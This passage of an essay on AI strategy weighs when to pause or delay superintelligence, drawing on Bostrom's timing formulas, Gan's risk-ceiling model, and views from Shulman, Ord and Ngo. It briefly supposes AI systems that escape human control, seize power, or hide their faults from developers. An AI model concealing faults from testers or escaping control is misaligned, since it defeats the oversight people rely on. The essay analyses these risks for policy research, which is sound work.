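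The argument is much weaker for systems that could escape human control. Gans was mainly concerned with harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, where people can often change course. Wide use is a poor way to test for a disaster if nobody could withdraw the system afterwards. Experience with weaker systems may still help, but only as far as their failures resemble those of more powerful ones.

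### Delay that costs lives

In these adoption models, the main loss from delay is economic output. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts the people who would die during the delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure disease and ageing. He compares launching one to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

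The 97 percent risk that is acceptable in his simplest model is consistent with the two-period model, because success adds 1,360 years to the average person's remaining life and a disaster takes away 40. The loss is about 3 percent of the gain, which makes L about 0.03. Most of the caution in the earlier examples came from assuming that the loss from a mistake would be at least half the gain from success.

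Bostrom then asked how long to wait if safety research keeps lowering the risk. People have a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year before the launch (m₀) and about 0.07 percent after a successful one (m₁). The chance of disaster starts at p and falls by a fixed percentage each year. If s is the continuous rate of that decline, the delay that gives people the longest expected lives is

t = (1/s) × ln[p(m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)],

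or zero if the part in square brackets is 1 or less. The formula gives these delays in years:

| Initial risk of disaster | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

Waiting is pointless if research barely reduces the risk, and a short wait is enough if research reduces it very quickly. Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is high and progress is fairly slow.

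The formula also implies a level of risk at which people should launch. If the risk starts high enough to justify any delay and falls by 10 percent a year, that level is about 19 percent, whether the risk began at 20 percent or 80. At that point, the gain and loss from another year of research are about equal. The risk would fall by about two percentage points, but 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, and most of them would have survived the launch.

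Bostrom tested several changes to these assumptions. In the basic model, longer delays become worthwhile if people care less about the distant future or are reluctant to gamble with their remaining years. A much better quality of life after the launch favours launching sooner. Old or ill people have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy, so no single date is best for everyone.

### Pausing once the system exists

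A constant rate of progress is unrealistic, because researchers can't study a superintelligent system before anyone knows how to build one. Bostrom therefore divides the time before launch into two phases. In the first, researchers work with weaker systems. The second begins once developers have a system capable of general intelligence and lasts until they fully deploy it. He expects rapid progress for the first weeks or months of the second phase, fairly fast progress for perhaps another year, and then diminishing returns.

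With this pattern, the best pause often comes at the start of the second phase and lasts a few months or years. In some of his scenarios, speeding up the first phase is worthwhile because it brings that productive period sooner. The result depends on his guess that safety research will suddenly become much easier. If the new system is good at hiding its faults, or competitors leave its developers no time to study it, hurrying through the first phase would gain little.

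He also modelled learning separately from repair. In this model, developers begin without knowing whether the risk is 1 percent, 99 percent or one of five levels in between. They test the system each time their work has cut its risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the actual risk. These tests are crude, since a system with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five. Even so, developers who choose a policy for responding to the tests, and are willing to act on bad results, do better on average than those who fix a launch date in advance, because they can launch sooner after repeated passes and wait longer after repeated failures.

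This version is closest to the two-period model, but Bostrom's other results depend mainly on how quickly safety research can make a dangerous system safe. A record of reversed conclusions offers hardly any evidence about that, though it offers some about how often people discover mistakes.

### Whose lives count

The main objection to Bostrom's argument is that it counts only people now alive. One critic, commenting on Bostrom's post, argued that this assumption determines the result of the calculations in advance. If extinction deprives each living person of 40 years and does no other harm, a small chance of living for centuries will outweigh almost any risk.

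The best length of delay depends heavily on the standard used. If the initial risk is 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about eight months. If the aim is instead to give humanity the best chance of survival, and the risk of extinction from everything else is 0.1 percent a year, the best wait lasts until the risk from AI is below 1 percent, which takes about 29 years. The 0.1 percent is only an assumption, but any figure far below the ordinary death rate would greatly lengthen the delay.

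A survival standard can still permit some risks. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a forerunner of Bostrom's paper, also weighs the dangers of launching AGI against those of waiting. Its author was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that people who valued only their own survival would accept higher risks.

Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse counting only existing people as his final view. He thinks it could be one part of a reasonable moral outlook, and that philosophers can usefully work out one part at a time. He also argued that governments act more as if they served their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. That is true, but it doesn't show that people are indifferent to extinction. Jan Kulveit pointed out that people alive today often want their children to be happy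 and the world not to end, and counting only their own healthy years leaves out those wishes.

Other critics questioned what the model leaves out. One thought a superintelligence that obeyed a few powerful people might let them dominate everyone else forever, which could be worse than death. If a failure can be much worse than losing 40 years of life, L is larger and the case for speed is weaker. Another wanted Bostrom to give more weight to the chance that medicine will extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom had considered this and agreed that such medicine would justify a longer delay. For example, if age-related decline slowed by 90 percent, fewer people would die during a 50-year wait than die in ten years at present rates.

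Häggström thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a risk, and Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. Better estimates can't settle this objection, because people may refuse to let someone else make that gamble for them even if a launch would lengthen the average life.

### How much safety a month of research buys

Bostrom's delays range from nothing to more than a decade, depending on how fast safety research lowers the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies what a regulator can promise without knowing that rate. The regulator wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe, but also to keep development no more than a year behind schedule because a rival might catch up.

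In Gan's main scenario, AI would take 18 months at full speed to go from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts in almost everything. Without additional safety knowledge, the final system's risk would be about 57 times the cap, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. If a laboratory devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months, which leaves some time for building the system.

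If research were half as productive, the same protection would take about 34 months, and no policy could keep both promises. Gan points out that nobody has measured this productivity. The scenario's figure comes from judgements by the AI Futures Project, which also put the risk of catastrophe at 75 percent if development goes ahead at full speed.

Gan proposes doing safety research first and then following the original development path, which takes advantage of growing computing power. If a laboratory's computing power quadruples in a year, a path that would have used half of it uses only an eighth after a year's delay, and the laboratory can use some of the rest for more safety research. In a version of this policy designed for low research productivity, the risk of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, while customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. If research is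 as productive as the scenario assumes, the version with the smallest loss to customers needs only seven and a half months of safety research at the start, and they lose about 4 percent.

In this model, existing systems can still cause a catastrophe during a pause, while developers work on safety. Gan distinguishes this risk from the risk of building something more powerful. The rival's progress sets a fixed deadline in the model, but a real rival might speed up on seeing the leader pause, or agree to slow down too. Even if every rival cooperated, the uncertainty about productivity would remain, and a regulator would have to choose the cap and the deadline before anyone could resolve it.

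## Deciding what to delay and what to do now

The same reversal rate can be a good reason to delay one thing and a poor reason to delay another. Governments and companies can delay advanced AI itself. Donors and researchers can save their money or effort for later. A single organisation can put off something it could never take back, such as publishing a model for anyone to download, while its competitors carry on. Four questions help to tell these cases apart, and they work best in this order:

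1. Can people undo the act? If they can do so cheaply, they may as well go ahead and correct any mistakes later.
2. Will time alone bring the missing knowledge? If not, people need a plan for finding it while they wait.
3. Will others act in the meantime?
4. Will the chance to act lapse?

| Question | Delaying advanced AI | Delaying money or research | Delaying one organisation's commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
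| Can people undo the act? | Not if they lose control of a superintelligence | They can redirect unspent money but not past work | They can withdraw an online service but not a published model |
| Will time alone bring knowledge? | Very little without safety research | Often, as the problem comes closer | Rarely |
| Will others act meanwhile? | Yes, without an agreement | Yes, which may save effort | Usually |
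| Will the chance lapse? | Yes, if rivals catch up or politics shifts | Yes, if AI arrives before the research is finished | Often |

The value of delay depends partly on what others do in the meantime. A donor who waits saves money if other researchers solve the problem first, but a company that holds back from building AI achieves less if a competitor builds it.

### A year's pause in AI development

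Gan's 18-month scenario, which begins once AI has automated software engineering and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe at full speed, gives a worked example of delaying advanced AI. Pausing for a month lowers the risk if

m × A > w,

where m measures how much a month's safety research reduces later danger, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the danger from running the existing model for another month. Gan measures danger on a scale where H corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−H), so A starts at 1.386. The existing model is still fairly safe at that point, and w is only 0.002. If the laboratory moves its research computing power into safety, m is 0.186, so each month of pause removes about 0.26 of the 1.386.

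A year-long pause at the start, devoted to safety research, cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. If the laboratory instead gives all its computing power to customers during the pause, it learns about a quarter as fast, and the same equations give a risk of about 57 percent. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the research. A pause that starts in about month 17 or later raises the risk, even if it is devoted to safety research, because the existing model is already dangerous and little of the danger is still ahead.

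The delay in the example takes up the whole year that Gan's deadline allows. A longer delay would require an agreement between governments. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) introduce an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo about his team's plan for the United States and China to slow AI development. One aim of the plan is to keep the transition reversible. Life would still change greatly during the slowdown, since only 8 percent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s.

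Like most of Bostrom's timing models, this calculation doesn't use the historical reversal rate, so the pause would still be worthwhile if nobody ever changed their mind about strategy.

### Saving a pause for later

Carl Shulman, who is known for detailed scenarios of how advanced AI might develop, told 80,000 Hours in 2024 why he had not supported the open letter calling for a six-month pause. He thought extra time would be most useful once AI was automating AI research, when having six months instead of two for certain safety tasks could make an enormous difference. He also expected politicians to have clearer evidence of danger by then. He thought an early pause, especially a voluntary one, might use up people's willingness to stop and would give influence to the companies that worried least, since only the others would take part.

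Shulman ranked a pause low among the things to ask of politicians, because it would antagonise opponents a great deal for a small gain in safety. He said he might think differently about a binding agreement that all the great powers supported. He preferred alignment work and reporting rules like those in President Biden's executive order. Those rules lapsed when President Trump revoked the order about six months after the interview.

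In *We're not ready*, Holden Karnofsky raised a narrower worry. He wrote that companies were far from ready even for early versions of dangerous models, but that calling for a pause might lead only some countries to stop. This worry is easier to accept than the idea that willingness runs out, because it depends on who has agreed to join, which people can observe.

In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo says he is "pretty skeptical" of Shulman's argument. He suggests treating many arguments about small, well-timed interventions like the pitch of an investor who agrees that the market is a bubble but promises to sell before it bursts. The investor has to predict what other people will do, which depends on what everyone else does. Anyone who saves a pause for later is similarly betting that companies and governments will still be willing to stop when they have far more money and power at stake.

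A little algebra shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose an early pause is worth e, a later one is worth l, and pausing early lowers the chance of the later pause by d. Saving the pause is better if

d × l > e.

If a later pause is worth five times as much as an early one, the early pause does net harm only if it reduces the chance of the later one by more than 20 percentage points. Shulman gave good reasons to think the later pause is worth much more, but there is hardly any evidence about how an early pause would affect its chances. An early pause could even raise them, if it gave governments practice in inspecting data centres. Anthropic's promise to pause is one example that counts against Shulman's case for waiting, because the company withdrew it as the more dangerous stage approached.

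Gan's model supports Shulman's view of when a pause matters most, because it starts at about the stage he had in mind. But in the model's main scenario, the best time to pause is right at the start of that stage. Shulman's argument therefore becomes a case for pausing as AI takes over more of the work of improving AI.

### When early effort pays

Delaying research often improves it. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord imagined someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may later find out that another danger was more important, that regulation would have helped more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway. Ord called the cause "nearsightedness", because people see a threat less clearly the further away it is.

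He also described four ways in which effort gains from coming early:

- **Course setting.** If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, finding out sooner saves more of its later work.
- **Self-improvement.** Someone who gets an education early has more years in which to use it.
- **Growth.** An hour spent recruiting people could well produce a hundred hours of work later, though a movement that grows too fast may lose its original values or collapse.
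- **Serial depth.** Some research has many steps that people must take one after another, so adding more researchers at the end doesn't help much. Ord was least certain about this one.

Ord thought specific research might be worth less than a tenth as much done early as done late, while course setting or growth might be worth ten times as much done early. He therefore recommended concentrating on course setting, self-improvement and growth for the next decade and putting more into specific research after that. He allowed for some early specific research, because it could show which dangers were real and attract academics to the field.

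The historical reversal rate supports only part of that estimate. Ord expected most of the risk from AI to come 25 to 35 years later. At a reversal rate of 1 to 5 percent a year, later discoveries would reverse 22 to 71 percent of conclusions within 25 years, so research resting on a single conclusion would keep 29 to 78 percent of its expected value. Ord's estimate of less than a tenth also depends on his other reasons, such as better tools arriving later or someone else doing the work.

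Suppose a donor had $1 million for technical research in 2014. The donor could invest the money, reverse that decision later, and learn more about AI for free in the meantime. At a real return of 3 percent, the money would have grown to about $1.34 million by 2024. If research was also ten times as useful per dollar by then, waiting was better unless AI had more than a 92 percent chance of arriving before then. But this assumes the money could still buy the research in time. If a solution takes fifteen years of successive steps, a donor who starts five years before the deadline will be too late, even if the money buys thirteen times as much useful research.

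Ord's advice looks mixed in hindsight. Much of the early work on hand-written AI became less relevant when language models took over, as nearsightedness would predict. But progress has been so fast that a schedule built around 2040 looks too slow, and some of the people brought in by the growth he favoured joined companies that are now racing. Ord later argued in *Broad Timelines* that nobody has enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world. He thought this uncertainty mattered even more for the field's overall mix of work than for any one person. A field can fund both work that helps only if transformative AI comes soon and work that needs decades, whereas an individual usually has to choose.

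### Questions to leave to later AI

*Which questions can't we punt?* applies similar reasoning to strategy itself. Researchers don't have time to answer every open question, but AI should eventually give them far more capacity to do so. The essay therefore argues that they should concentrate on decisions people have to make before then. It suggests that this early period will end shortly after the capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times its present level. Its rough guess is that the period will end five years from now, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years.

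On this view, people can mostly postpone designing laws for living alongside superintelligent agents, or deciding who should own distant galaxies. They need to ask now whether AI could seize power before it becomes superintelligent, which parts of government would stop working, and which early choices would be hard to reverse. They should also keep working on basic concepts, because AI may learn to answer questions within an existing framework before it can devise a better one. The essay recommends a low-effort first answer even to postponed questions, in case the forecast is wrong.

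That precaution deserves more weight than it may seem to. Let h be the chance that AI help arrives in time, and suppose that if it does, today's work turns out to be worth only a hundredth as much. Today's work then keeps this share of its value:

h/100 + (1 − h).

If help has a 90 percent chance of arriving in time (h = 90 percent), a hundredfold increase in capacity leaves today's work with about 11 percent of its value, rather than 1 percent. At h = 50 percent, the work keeps about half its value. Help could easily come too late if AI got better at engineering before it got better at strategy, or if companies kept their best systems to themselves.

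People would also need reasons to trust the answers. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that people might well doubt ChatGPT's advice on how to regulate AI companies if its proposal favoured its maker. He suggested using weaker but trusted models to cross-examine stronger ones, and having independent groups test models for honesty. Researchers would have to develop these checks before anyone relied on the advice.

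Shulman also pointed out that AI could learn from history about the romantic lives of 100 million people as largely separate cases, but large events affect everyone at once, so they provide far fewer independent examples. Strategic conclusions about AI are hard to test for the same reason, so AI advisers may also reverse their conclusions fairly often.

### Holding back a product

Anthropic acted alone when it delayed releasing its chatbot in 2022, and Ngo gives the company credit for this. Anthropic could have launched Claude and taken it offline again, but it could not have called off a race once investors and rivals had seen the product. Waiting would not have taught it much about how to avoid a race. The delay was useful only until OpenAI launched ChatGPT. By waiting, Anthropic also lost the chance to be first and the attention and money that followed.

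The historical rate would have been a weak reason for this delay. At a reversal rate of 5 percent a year, a six-month wait has about a 2.5 percent chance of exposing a mistaken conclusion. The better reason was to postpone the race, and the likely benefit depended on the number of competitors. If one rival has a 10 percent chance of launching in any month, holding back delays the race by ten months on average. With five such rivals, the average falls to about two and a half months.

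Individuals who hold back also lose out. According to Ngo, a researcher known as Janus knew how to make models reason step by step more than a year before the method became common, but didn't publicise it widely for fear of speeding up AI. Jan Kulveit, whose own group got little credit for its restraint, pointed out that people admire Kokotajlo for the way he left OpenAI, while someone wise enough never to join would have struggled to get noticed. Another commenter said that a few million dollars wasn't worth dying sooner for. Kulveit doubted that most people could keep reasoning this way for long.

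### When more time would not have helped

In three of the four clear reversals among the famous cases, the decisive argument was already in print or people could have worked it out. More time would have helped only if somebody had used it to look for that argument, and a critic can do that without a long delay. Suppose a plan has a 30 percent chance of being mistaken, half of such mistakes can be found by argument alone, and a month of hostile review finds a third of those. The review then has a 5 percent chance of exposing an error, the same as a year of waiting at the top of the historical range.

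But people also have to act on a good argument. OpenAI kept its public position on openness for years after its research director had privately accepted the case against it. An organisation that pays for criticism should therefore decide in advance who has the authority to stop the plan being criticised.

Some lessons require real systems. MIRI's leaders could not have learned from debate in 2016 what they learned from GPT-4. Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress once researchers have the real system, which can even justify hurrying to build it. In one scenario, AGI would become available in five years by default, but under some of the assumptions he tries, people should hurry enough to launch it after 1.3 years.

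Gan tested a milder version of this idea by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and that half the knowledge gained at the start no longer applies by then. Either assumption alone hardly changes the result. With both, the best time for a year's pause moves from the start to about month nine, and the remaining risk is 27 percent instead of 30. Better systems to study are therefore a reason to postpone a pause somewhat, but the gain is small even when both assumptions favour it. Bostrom also notes that the world may become more dangerous as AI nears AGI, through new biological weapons, drone swarms or war, which would be a reason to keep a late pause short.

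The advice to wait is also a strategic conclusion that a new argument could reverse. How much this matters depends on how easily people can end the pause. Suppose a five-year pause gains 1 unit of value a year if it is right and loses 1 a year if it is wrong, and there is a 30 percent chance that it is wrong. If people would discover the error after a year and could end the pause immediately, its expected value is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 1 = 3.2. If they would have to continue for all five years, it is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2. Anyone proposing a pause should therefore say in advance how it would end.

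### Practical advice and its costs

At the end of his 2014 talk, Bostrom said he had no "crisp answer" for people who suspect they are missing a crucial consideration. He offered six things to try a little of:

| Suggestion | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Don't rush into acts that nobody can undo | People lose the benefits of acting, and rivals may go first |
| Pay for analysis that could find missing considerations | The analysts could have done direct work |
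| Assume that a new argument changes less than it seems to | People respond too slowly when the argument is right |
| Take several moral theories into account | Nobody knows how much weight each deserves |
| Give more weight to near-term and convenient goals | The largest dangers may get less attention |
| Improve society's ability to deliberate wisely | Progress is slow and hard to measure |

The advice to discount new arguments is easy to apply. Suppose a new argument changes the apparent value of a project from 10 to −10. Someone who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a further argument will restore the original value should value the project at 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 10 = −4. That is still a reason to stop the project, but a much weaker reason than −10 to campaign against it.

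Bostrom suggested handling moral uncertainty by imagining a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be true, and the delegates bargain. Delegates for people now alive might accept a longer pause before superintelligence is launched in return for faster medical research. Such a deal could suit both sides better than the result of a simple vote.

Ngo thinks people should make personal choices as if they were deciding for many others too, because others will copy them or reason in the same way. Someone who follows this rule is less likely to join a reckless company in the hope of limiting the damage, or to race because "we're the good guys". Ngo admits that the rule is blunt and gives up some value. It will sometimes keep a careful person out of a job that a careless one then takes.

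Ngo also wants people to state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to say so when those beliefs prove wrong or stop being their reasons. This costs little money, but it can be embarrassing and gives critics something to quote. He prefers individuals to make these statements because no particular person has to answer for a group's statement. He argues that if Amodei had publicly discussed his intention not to advance AI capabilities, staff could have responded when Anthropic began to lead. Anthropic did publish a similar intention in 2023, but it did not say what would change its mind. Ngo also thinks people should sometimes give up money, prestige or power, despite the drawback that Kulveit described.

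Organisations can apply some of this advice through staged commitments. An organisation commits itself only to the next step, says what evidence it would need before going further, and sets a date for reviewing the decision. OpenAI did part of this in 2019, when it promised to discuss its GPT-2 strategy again after six months. The method suits decisions that an organisation can make in stages, such as releasing a model to a few partners before offering it to everyone. It takes time and testing, and each review gives people with something to gain another chance to loosen the conditions. Outside reviewers and conditions published in advance would make that harder. Every review of a superintelligence that nobody could switch off would have to happen before its launch.
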